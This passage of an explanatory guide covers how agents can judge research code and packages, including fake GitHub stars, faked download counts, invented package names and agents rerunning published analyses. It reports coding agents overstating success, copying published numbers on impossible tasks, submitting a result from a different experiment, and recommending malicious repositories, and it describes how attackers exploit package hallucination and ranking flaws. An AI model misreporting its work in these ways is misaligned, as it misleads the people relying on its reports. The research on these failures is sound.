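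A package can also appear to have stars that belong to another project. Koch and colleagues found a Ruby package with 1,953 downloads whose registry entry linked to the repository of React, a JavaScript library with more than 216,000 stars and no Ruby code. An agent that followed the link would credit the package with React's popularity.

All these studies compare stars with use. They don't test whether code with more stars is more likely to be correct or safe.

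### How StarScout finds suspicious stars

People buy and sell GitHub stars because so many others choose software by them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) found that sellers charged between $0.10 and $2 per star in July 2024, often delivering within days or hours. At the lowest price, 9,000 stars would cost $900. Some projects trade stars with each other or offer gifts for them, and the paper counts those stars as fake too.

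He et al. built a detector called StarScout and ran it on a public archive of GitHub activity containing 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. StarScout looks for two patterns that sellers of fake stars can't easily avoid, because they must either create throwaway accounts or reuse accounts for many customers, and they promise fast delivery.

The first pattern is low activity. An account stars one repository, takes at most one other action there on the same day, and then shows no further activity.

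The second pattern is "lockstep", in which a group of accounts stars the same repositories within short periods. In the paper's example, accounts a, b and c are in lockstep on repositories x, y and z because at least two of the three accounts starred each repository within 30 days. Accounts a and b might star x in January, b and c might star y in March, and a and c might star z in May. No account has starred all three repositories, so a search for identical histories would miss the group.

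StarScout looks for groups of at least 50 accounts (*n*) and 10 repositories (*m*) in which every repository got stars from at least 25 of the accounts (ρ × *n*, with ρ = 0.5) within 30 days (Δt). The 30-day window can fall at a different time for each repository. Checking every possible group would take too long, so StarScout uses an algorithm that Facebook has used against fake Likes. The algorithm starts from a few repositories and expands the group step by step, and it can miss groups.

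Innocent users can fit these patterns, such as a student who opens an account, stars one project for a course and never comes back. StarScout therefore ignores any repository with fewer than 50 suspected stars. He and colleagues chose that cutoff because sellers often require a minimum order of 50. StarScout misses smaller orders, and at least one seller accepted orders of 20.

Honest repositories can also have many fake stars, because fake accounts star popular projects too, apparently to look normal. A later filter keeps only repositories that probably ran a fake-star campaign. In at least one month, the repository must have gained more than 50 suspected stars, and these must have been more than half of that month's total. Suspected stars must also make up more than 10% of all the stars it ever received, so a repository with 9,000 stars could have bought 800 of them without being flagged.

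### What the fake stars promoted

StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. Filtering left 18,617 repositories with fake star campaigns, involving 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million suspected fake stars. The paper's introduction reports the 6.0 million stars and the 18,617 repositories together, although the first figure is from before filtering and the second from after it. An agent that divided the first by the second would get 322 suspected fake stars per campaign, instead of the 205 obtained from the filtered figures.

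These campaigns accounted for only about 1% of all stars in the period, but the stars were concentrated in relatively few repositories. Campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. At the peak, in July 2024, 16.7% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had run a campaign. An agent looking for newly popular code would have come across these repositories far more often than one would expect from the 1% figure.

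About 90% of the flagged repositories had already disappeared from GitHub. Their names mostly advertised pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and He and colleagues infer that most of them spread malware. The researchers couldn't inspect the deleted code, but similar repositories still online contained malware. Most campaigns were brief, with 84% of the repositories active for less than ten days.

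The team also sorted some of the 1,783 surviving repositories by hand. About 23% of these were spam or phishing. AI projects were the largest group of apparently legitimate ones, at 17%. Many of them held the code for academic papers or came from startups, the kinds of projects a research agent looks for. Scaling up the sample suggests a total of fewer than 300 flagged AI projects, but they made up 25 of the 78 flagged repositories that reached GitHub's Trending page, where many developers look for new tools.

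### How far to trust a flag

To find out how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues ran it on a known malware campaign. It detected 81% of the campaign's 847 repositories and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. A legitimate-looking project that buys stars slowly might be much harder to catch.

Wrong flags are harder to count because outsiders can't tell whether a star is genuine. The team instead checked how many flagged repositories and accounts no longer existed, assuming that GitHub removes many of those involved in fraud.

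| Share no longer on GitHub | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories with the low-activity pattern | 14% | 79% |
| Repositories with the lockstep pattern | 82% | 91% |
| All flagged repositories | 70% | 90% |
| All flagged accounts | 19% | 57% |

Among randomly chosen repositories with at least 50 stars, 5% had been removed, as had 3.5% of the accounts that starred such repositories. The flagged repositories and accounts are clearly unusual. But GitHub removes malware whether or not its stars are fake, so these rates are better evidence about the malware than about projects whose owners only wanted attention.

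He and colleagues point out that even if 99% of the flags were right, about 180 repositories would be wrongly flagged, and they avoid naming any that aren't obviously malicious. The error rate would be higher among the repositories an agent can still find. Honest repositories rarely disappear, so nearly all of those 180 would be among the 1,783 flagged repositories still online, or about one in ten. An agent should treat a flag as a reason to inspect the code, not as proof that its owner cheated.

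### Do bought stars work?

He et al. also modelled how many real stars a repository gained in the months after it received fake ones. Doubling one month's fake stars was associated with about 5% more real stars the next month and 2% more the month after, while doubling the real stars was associated with about 29% more the next month. After two months the link turned negative, and repositories with more past fake stars in total gained slightly fewer real ones. These associations don't prove that the fake stars caused the changes, since an owner who buys stars may also neglect the software.

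Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, ran field experiments to test whether higher star and download counts cause more people to use or contribute to a package. They raised the median star count of some packages from 0 to between 20 and 69, depending on the group, and found no clear effect on downloads or contributions three months later. Raising other packages' median download count from about 20 to 100 also had little effect. These were small boosts to obscure packages, so thousands of fake stars might still increase downloads or contributions.

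Neither result is very reassuring about malware. Two months of extra attention does little for a startup that wants lasting users, but most of the malicious repositories were active for far less time than that.

### Faked downloads and rankings

Download counts can also mislead, because a package can be downloaded without anyone wanting to use it. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry counts every package file it serves, including those fetched by automated build servers, by mirrors that copy the registry and by robots that analyse packages. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes attackers who exploited this traffic by publishing 724 versions of a malicious npm package. This gave the package about 50,000 downloads and made its release history look well established. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer at the security company Secure.com, told ReversingLabs that such signals measure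 attention rather than safety.

Faked downloads can have a large effect when a marketplace ranks by them. ClawHub is a marketplace for "skills", packages of instructions and code that give an AI agent a new ability. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports a flaw that let anyone inflate a skill's download count. The company's researchers used it to move a test skill to first place. According to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill*, users and agents then ran the skill about 3,900 times in six days. This result may differ from the field experiments because the skill appeared at the top of a list, while a package with 60 stars is still hard to find. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) found that changes to a skill's description could also improve its position, even when it had no downloads.

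Ratings can be faked too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry where clients rate AI agents. On the Ethereum blockchain, suspected fake feedback affected 81% of the agents that met the registry's standard and offered a service. That was the highest share of any category, and these are the agents a careful client would be most likely to consider.

An agent can't easily compare popularity across marketplaces either. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 skills, had to analyse its two marketplaces separately because one shows stars and the other shows downloads.

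Attackers still use fake popularity. In December 2026, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a malware campaign on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* (Antipov, 2026) adds that hundreds of thousands of stars were part of the deception.

But malware doesn't always need stars to reach an agent's user. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes about 7,600 malicious repositories, some of which also appeared in public registries of AI tools. When the researchers asked for a free tool to connect an AI model to Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT recommended a malicious repository with five stars. Claude Code offered another malicious repository as a usable alternative in one run, but in other runs it looked at the contents more closely and refused to recommend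 it. A minimum star count would have excluded the Walmart repository, but another in the same campaign had 90 stars, more than twice as many as the honest preprint's code.

### What to check instead of the total

The best-tested alternative is to look at who starred a repository and when, as StarScout does. An agent with only one repository's list of stars can look for accounts whose only activity was starring it, but the deletion rates suggest that this is weak evidence unless those accounts also account for most of a sudden spike in stars. A spike alone proves little, because *What's in a GitHub Star?* found that repositories tend to gain more stars just after their release. Finding groups of accounts that star in lockstep requires data on many repositories, so an agent would do better to use an existing service, such as the security company Socket, which has built StarScout into its alerts.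 These alerts flagged only 283 of two million customer software inventories, which suggests that few of the packages companies use have a history of fake stars.

An active issue page, where users report problems, is a plausible sign of real use. He et al. found that repositories with fake-star campaigns had fewer issues, comments and proposed code changes than ordinary ones. They didn't test how well an agent could sort repositories this way, but reading the issues can settle a particular case. One repository in the study had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes, and an issue that warned of malware in the code.

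The number of other packages that depend on a package is also a plausible signal, but it is less well supported. About 70% of the packages linked to flagged repositories had no dependents. The study gives no matching figure for ordinary packages, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. Research code also often isn't published as a package at all. Dependents can be faked too. *how to ruin all of package management* (2025) points out that the count rises whenever someone publishes a package that lists yours as a dependency.

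Rejecting new repositories would exclude most of the short-lived malware, but it would also exclude the code for the hospital's three-week-old preprint. Older repositories can be unsafe too. One that He and colleagues examined looked like an ordinary machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* suggests combining several warning signs, such as a new account, hundreds of stars but no watchers, and a download hosted outside GitHub. These are sensible reasons to look closer, though the guide doesn't test how often legitimate projects share them.

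The hospital's agent should therefore give little weight to the gap between 9,000 stars and 35, and should read both programs' issue pages. If several users of the older program report that it fills in impossible values for patients with a single visit, their reports are much better evidence than either star count of how it would handle the hospital's records.

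## What repositories and packages say about themselves

Besides star and download counts, the hospital's agent can read what each repository's authors have written about their code. The preprint's repository might have a clear README, an open licence, a citation file and green badges. All of this takes minutes to produce, and a language model can write most of it.

| What the agent sees | What it is for | Who checks it |
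|---|---|---|
| README | Explains what the code does and how to run it | Nobody |
| Licence | Sets out what others may do with the code | Nobody checks that the authors had the right to grant it |
| CITATION.cff | Gives the citation that the authors would like others to use | Nobody |
| Badge | Shows a status, such as "tests passing" | Depends on where the image comes from |
| Link from a package's page to a repository | Points to the source code | Usually nobody |
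| Version history | Lists changes and releases with their dates | The registry dates each release, but authors can put any date on a change |

Some of these matter for reasons other than credibility. Without a licence, for instance, the hospital may have no right to use the code. An author can paste in a green badge image that never changes, so the agent should follow the badge's link to the test results.

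The citation file is not evidence of quality, even though GitHub turns it into an official-looking "Cite this repository" button. It also often disagrees with the project's other metadata. *Does Research Software Agree with Itself?* (Shan, 2026) compared up to seven sources of metadata for each of 117 research software projects. Of the 62 projects with at least two comparable sources, 52 (84%) had a conflict over the title, authors, version, year or DOI. Half of the conflicts that Shan examined by hand arose because one source described the software and another described the paper about it. Others were harmless, such as "mpi4py" in one place and "MPI for Python" in another. Because conflicts are so common, an agent shouldn't judge a project less credible because of one, but a conflict over the version could lead it to run different code from the paper's.

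A publisher can link a package to the repository of a popular project it has nothing to do with, as happened with the Ruby package that pointed to React. Shan's software searched for packages that had a project's name and also linked back to its repository, but two of the packages it found did not belong to the project they linked to.

### Statements that a third party backs

Other evidence comes from a service or a reviewer, so the author can't simply type it in. Zenodo, a research archive, stores a fixed copy of a release and gives it a DOI. An agent that uses the DOI gets the same files as earlier readers, even if the repository has since changed, but Zenodo doesn't review the code. PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, separates links it has verified from links the publisher merely entered. A verified link shows that the publisher controls the repository, so a false link like the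 one to React would have appeared as unverified.

A public test log shows which tests ran on which version of the code and whether they passed. If GitHub's servers ran the tests, the authors can't easily fake the log. But they still chose the tests, so a pass might show only that the program starts.

Some conferences go further and have reviewers examine the code. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the proceedings of many computer science conferences, awards badges with easily confused names. "Artifacts Available" means only that the authors put their materials in a permanent archive. "Artifacts Evaluated – Functional" means reviewers found the materials documented, complete and able to run, and "Results Reproduced" means another team obtained the main results with the authors' materials. An agent should look for the badge on the publisher's page for the paper, because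 anyone can copy the image into a README. Even a genuine badge covers only the version the reviewers saw.

### What signed provenance proves

Signed provenance is a record of where a package file came from. On npm and PyPI it works roughly like this:

1. A maintainer tells the registry which repository may publish the package, and which workflow (a script of build steps) in that repository.
2. For each release, a hosting service such as GitHub runs the workflow on its own servers and issues a short-lived token that identifies it.
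3. Sigstore, a signing service, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that names the repository, the workflow and the branch or tag.
4. The workflow signs a statement that ties the package file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to the source code and the build. The signature goes into a public log.
5. Before installing, the user's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and confirms that the repository is the one the user expected.

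If every check passes, the file came from that workflow in that repository and nobody has altered it since. The checks don't show whether the source code is correct or harmless. An attacker can build a package from a repository full of malware and give it provenance that passes every check. An attacker who takes over a real project's workflow can do the same in the project's name. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own approved workflows.

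Missing provenance is weak evidence too. Among npm packages that release regularly, Santos-Grueiro found provenance for 51% of popular ones and 26% of randomly chosen ones. A release without provenance might be a better warning sign if the package's earlier releases had it, because someone who steals a maintainer's password can upload a file without going through the workflow. The installer pnpm has an optional rule that blocks such releases. But of 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised, only 17.5% had any earlier evidence that the rule could use for comparison. The rule also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

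In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction of 12 attacks, refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, compared with 17 for pnpm's rule. Waiting works only because somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. It also conflicts with the common advice to install the newest version, which *YUL* (2026) enforces by stopping coding agents from declaring older ones. There are good reasons for that advice. *YUL* cites research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, found that agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time. The hospital's agent could reasonably take the newest version that has been out for a day or more, and make an exception for urgent security fixes.

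This evidence helps only if agents look at it, and they hardly ever do. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) added signatures, provenance statements and similar files to copies of six research software projects, then asked assistants to install the copies. In nine of 1,920 trials with three models, the assistant opened one of these files before deciding whether to install. All nine were with Claude Sonnet 5. No assistant ran a command to verify any of the files, so forged signatures worked as well as valid ones. In a smaller test, Claude Fable 5 opened none of the files in 50 trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol opened none in 72. The assistants worked offline on software that the user had already chosen, and they might check more when they choose it themselves. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) found that agents were much better at noticing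 suspicious package names than untrustworthy download sources.

### Packages that don't exist

Language models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the packages against the full PyPI and npm package lists. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% were invented, and these included 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

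Models produce many of these names repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Anyone can therefore ask a model the same questions, collect the names that recur, and register malware under them.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same as commercial models in 2024. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the rest. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Churilov took package names from the generated code, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list the packages they needed. The five models had 104 invented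 names in common. Small models can still do far worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 63% of the Rust packages it recommended.

Models also accept invented package names from users. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 open models to use packages that don't exist. The models caught 86% of misspelled real names but made up code for plausibly spelled fictional names 94% of the time. One model attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which would discourage a reader from looking it up.

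These studies tested models answering from memory. An agent can search a registry, which should help, but there is less evidence about how agents behave. In *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), researchers published a harmless placeholder under the name of a skill that models had invented. Claude Code recommended the skill and, when told to install it, found and installed the placeholder. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports a similar problem with GitHub repositories, where models named the wrong owner for 92% of recent trending ones.

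### Why finding the package proves little

An agent should always look up each package name before installing it, to guard against invented names. Suppose it recalls 1,000 package names, of which 40 are invented. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%, within about six months. At that rate, the lookup would miss fewer than one of the 40 on average, since it misses only invented names that someone has registered.

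But the rate is probably too low. Both Churilov and Spracklen and colleagues treated a name as real if a package already had it, so they missed any invented name that someone had registered before the test. Churilov found at least 23 suggested names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. The average also includes thousands of names that no attacker would bother with. Checking that a package exists can't distinguish a genuine package from a malicious one that is already registered, because both exist and the likelihood ratio is therefore 1.

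A high download count doesn't prove that a package is credible either. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package as "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept inventing, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of those downloads may have been automated, but the count would have reassured an agent that checked it.

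The registry's date for the first release is more useful. If a model suggests a package from memory, but the package was first released after the model's training ended, the model can't have learned about it in training and may have invented the name. Better still, the agent can take the package name from the instructions in the preprint's own repository and check that the package's provenance leads back there. Asking the model to double-check is less effective. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025), having models confirm that packages existed before rewriting the code roughly halved the share of invented names.

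Python code can import a package under a different name from the one used to install it, so a failed lookup doesn't always mean the name is invented. Code that uses scikit-learn, for example, imports "sklearn". Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier list of shared inventions for this reason.

### Automated security scores

OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, automates some of the inspection. According to *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022), it scores a repository from 0 to 10 on each of 18 security practices and combines the scores into a weighted average, with the most critical practices counting four times as much as the least. One of the 18, "Maintained", reflects recent activity, so the hospital's 2019 repository, unchanged for two years, would probably score 0 on it. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF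 Scorecard* (2026) cites a study in which 75.9% of Python packages also scored 0, so a zero is normal and hardly helps to tell an abandoned program from a finished one.

Researchers cannot easily tell whether a high overall score predicts fewer vulnerabilities, because they can count only the vulnerabilities that people have reported. A popular package with careful maintainers attracts more scrutiny, and may have more reports than a dangerous package that nobody has examined. Packages that follow good practices could therefore have more reported vulnerabilities, even if those practices prevent some. An agent can use the individual scores to decide what to inspect, but it has no sound way to turn the total into a probability that the code is safe. A missing score is even less informative. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) ran the tool where no score existed and still got none for about 15%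 of 172,999 npm repositories.

### What makes an agent choose one package over another

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a README's wording, a repository's stars or a package's downloads affect which repository or package a coding agent picks. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned related experiment that will test whether lists of approved or forbidden libraries change an agent's choice.

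Most other studies only observe what models choose. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models consistently preferred established libraries to fast-rising ones. That could mean they value popularity, or just that they saw more examples of the older libraries in training. Agents may also avoid the choice altogether. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests in 20 categories. Its most common single answer was to write its own solution, which it did in 12 of the categories, though any particular tool could be chosen in only one. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), only 1.3% of 26,760 code changes by agents added a new dependency.

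The closest experiments concern tools that a model can call, such as a calendar or a search function. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) made several edits at once to a tool's description, including adding a usage example, without changing the tool itself. Two models used the version with the edited description more than 11 times as often as the original. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) tested five models on tools that did similar jobs. The format of a tool's inputs had the largest effect on which one the models chose. Descriptions that explained those inputs also helped, and the tool's name mattered less than its position in the list.

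A README is also written by someone who wants others to use the code, so it could plausibly sway an agent in the same way. But an agent choosing a package can open the code and try it, which the models in the 2026 tool experiment couldn't do. In that experiment, stating the task's requirements explicitly could override the effect of list position. The hospital's team might therefore get a better choice by telling the agent exactly what the program must handle, such as patients with a single visit, than by asking for the best package.

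## Rerunning the code

An agent that has a paper's code and data can run the analysis itself, which busy human readers rarely do. The hospital's agent could try this with the 2019 paper, to see whether the authors' script still produces the published error rate. It would need to take five steps:

1. Get the code and the data. SCORE's researchers managed this for only about a fifth of papers, so many attempts end here.
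2. Rebuild the environment by installing the programming language and packages in the versions that the authors used.
3. Find the script that produces the result and run it, after deleting any old output files that the agent could mistake for new ones.
4. Compare the new number with the published one, using a margin chosen in advance.
5. If the numbers differ, find out where the two analyses part ways, for example by checking whether the script uses as many patients as the paper reports.

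The agent should do all this on an isolated machine, because even code with a signed record of its origin can be malicious. *CORE-Bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents rerun published code, puts each task in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. The machine should hold no passwords, and it should be disconnected from the internet before the agent runs the code on real patient records.

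### Why reruns fail

Most failures are weak evidence about the finding.

| What goes wrong | Likely reason | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code or data are missing | The authors didn't share them, or a link has died | Whether the result is right |
| A package won't install, or a file path exists only on the authors' computer | The code is old, or nobody prepared it for other machines | Whether the result is right |
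| The run takes too long | The job is large, or the agent has got stuck | Whether the result is right |
| The number is slightly off | Random variation, rounding or newer software | Whether the paper contains an error at all |
| The number is far off | The agent ran the wrong analysis, the authors left out a step, or the paper is wrong | Which of these happened |
| The code does something that the paper doesn't describe | The authors made a mistake or described their method badly | Whether the conclusion would change |

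When a rerun fails, the agent is often at fault. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined 56 failures in 390 runs on tasks that agents could solve. In 18 of them, the agent had calculated or reported the wrong quantity. Another 17 ran out of time, mostly because the agent kept trying fixes that didn't work. Only six failed because packages wouldn't install. One agent found its data folder empty, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment.

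Results also depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in one scaffold and 51% in another. Agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that gave up on the authors' code and wrote their own. The gap was just as wide on tasks where both approaches occurred, so it probably isn't explained by agents rewriting code mainly on harder tasks.

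A failed rerun is stronger evidence of a problem if the agent rarely fails when nothing is wrong. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents on 54 papers, almost entirely on results that people had already reproduced. Anthropic's Claude Code got every result right for 78% of the papers, and OpenAI's Codex did so for 36%. If both agents always failed on papers whose results can't be reproduced, a failure by Claude Code would be about 4.5 times as likely when the materials have a real problem as when they don't, and a failure by Codex only 1.6 times as likely.

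### When an agent reports success

Agents sometimes report a match without having run anything. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. When Claude Code and Codex had only the available code and data, they recognised every impossible task. When they also had the paper, accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex, because they tended to copy the published number. Claude Code then gave an answer on about 37% of the impossible tasks and the right answer on about 96% of the others, so a matching number from it was only about 2.6 times as likely on a possible task as on an impossible one.

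The team also tried telling the agents to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published results. They report that this reduced Claude Code's accuracy on the impossible tasks from 100% to 70%. But the agents also had the paper in this test, and Claude Code had scored 63% with the paper alone, so the instruction itself doesn't seem to have lowered its accuracy. The instruction may have hurt Codex, which fell from 90% to 60%. These figures are rough, since each comes from 30 attempts.

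An agent's own verdict on whether it succeeded isn't much help, because agents can both overstate and understate their success. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had a separate model audit the logs of agents that were reproducing machine-learning papers. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditor found only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, but the auditor found 27. In Nadgir and colleagues' repeated trials, agents succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance.

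The hospital's team should therefore read the log of the run as well as the agent's summary. It could also give the agent the paper's methods but hide the paper's results until the run has finished.

### What the benchmarks measure

Three well-known benchmarks test different parts of this work.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Early best score | Recent best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | Reruns published code and answers questions about the results | 19% (2024) | 100% (2026, corrected version) |
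| PaperBench | Rebuilds a machine-learning paper without the authors' code | 21% (2025) | 63.5% (version unclear) |
| REPRO-Bench | Judges how reproducible a social science paper is, on a scale from 1 to 4 | 21.4% (2025) | 50.9% (2026, corrected version) |

CORE-Bench's team considers it solved. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. Correcting grading errors raised the second score to 95%. Nadgir and colleagues later corrected more errors and removed shortcuts, such as answers agents could read from old output files. Claude Opus 4.6 still got all 39 tasks right. Two versions of Codex also got full marks on 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics.

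A perfect score on CORE-Bench means that an agent can rerun code that people have already run successfully, usually in under 45 minutes, and find particular numbers in the output. Agents may also score higher because they recognise the paper. On the benchmark's social science tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. Without that information, Claude Code scored 89% and Codex scored 76%.

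Current scores for PaperBench are harder to find. The benchmark has 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference, and a model grades each attempt against a detailed list of requirements. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists only one model, Kimi K2.5, at 63.5%, and doesn't specify whether the score is for the full test or an easier version that grades the code without running it. Cost may be one reason scores are scarce. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) puts the cost of a full evaluation at about $832.

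PaperBench scores also include partial credit, so a score of 63.5% doesn't mean the model reproduced 63.5% of the papers. In *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 12 research areas, the best agent earned 59% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 14% of the 93 tasks.

RECLAIM shows how much the authors' code helps. Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and gave agents whatever the authors had released. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when code, data and trained models were available, 27% when it had to train the model, and 15% when it had to write the code. The most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. More computing time probably wouldn't have helped much, since failed attempts used on average only 29% of the time allowed. To save money, the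 team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so the best current agents may do considerably better.

REPRO-Bench comes closest to testing what a reader wants to know, because the agent has to decide whether any problems it finds matter. People had already checked its 112 papers. The best agent in *REPRO-Bench* (2025) chose the right score 21.4% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A better scaffold raised this to 36.6%, and *PaperRepro* (2026) reached 50.9% on a corrected version. Agents are evidently much better at getting code to run than at judging what the results mean for the paper.

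### An experiment with 103 teams

Judging a paper also means finding mistakes in its code. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, May 2026) reports the largest experiment on this, which compared people with and without AI. The organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, look for errors in its code or data, and propose two robustness checks.

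Some teams used no AI and others could use ChatGPT as they liked. People in the AI-led teams had to pass everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance, without reading the paper or looking at the code and data themselves.

| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
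| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Brodeur and colleagues called an error major if it could in principle affect the claim. The AI-assisted teams and the teams without AI differed clearly only in how many major errors they found. The evidence for this difference is weaker than for the 37% reproduction rate, because the number of errors found varied widely between teams. No group did well, and on average teams missed about 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about.

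The AI-led results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The events ran between February and November 2024 and used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and people had to pass files and error messages back and forth. A current agent opens the files and runs the code itself. Brodeur and colleagues say the 37% is probably a lower bound.

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with newer agents. In the closest study, a small one by Nadgir and colleagues, five of the authors reproduced results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex. Working alone took about twice as long. Five of the 25 solo sessions hit the three-hour limit, but none of the 25 sessions with the agent did. The agent did all the work in 19 of its sessions. The study measured speed but didn't count coding errors or establish whether the results were right, so it's still unknown whether people who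 work with a current agent overlook more major errors.

### A result that reruns perfectly and is wrong

Before the events, Brodeur and his co-organisers chose papers with known coding errors, such as incorrectly merged datasets, and reproduced the selected results. The errors didn't prevent this because rerunning code repeats any mistakes in it.

Suppose the hospital's agent reruns the code from the 2019 paper. The authors hid 1,000 blood-test values and had their program fill in each one by copying the value from the most similar record. The published average error is 4 units, compared with 8 for a simpler method that uses the average for patients of the same age and sex. The agent gets exactly 4 and 8.

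But the authors' hospital had exported many records twice, so 600 of the 1,000 hidden values had a visible copy elsewhere in the file. The program found those copies and made no error on the 600, while on the other 400 it was off by 10 units on average. Its average error across all 1,000 was therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10, or 4 units. On new patients, who have no duplicate records, the program would be off by 10 units on average and the simpler method by 8, so the paper recommends the worse method.

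This is a leaked test set, meaning the program being tested had access to the answers. Reading the code might not reveal the problem, because the duplicates are in the data. The agent could find it by searching for repeated records and rerunning the script without them, which is a robustness check. It could also try both methods on the hospital's own records.

An invented dataset would pass a rerun just as easily, because a correct script would produce the published result from made-up patient records every time. A successful rerun rules out some problems, such as a typing error in a table or numbers that no analysis produced. But SCORE's results suggest that it gives little reason to expect the finding to hold elsewhere.

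### When a rerun is worth its price

Agents can now rerun code cheaply. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $87.16 to attempt all 45 tasks in Claude Code, or about $2 each. In RECLAIM, an attempt cost $12.21 on average, mostly for graphics processors. Because most attempts failed, each confirmed reproduction cost $66. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 for people to reproduce an economics study.

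A rerun is worth paying for only if it might change what the reader does. Its value is roughly:

(chance of catching a false result × harm avoided) − (chance of a false alarm × harm caused)

Suppose the hospital's agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the 2019 result is wrong, and that a rerun would expose one wrong result in ten. The rerun then has a 5% chance of catching a false result. If relying on a false result would waste $2,000 of staff time, the rerun saves $100 on average. But the agent might also fail to run sound code one time in ten, which adds a 5% chance that the hospital loses $400 by switching to a worse method. That reduces the average saving by $20, to $80. On these invented figures, the agent should pay $2 or $12 for a rerun, but the hospital shouldn't pay a person $365 to do it.

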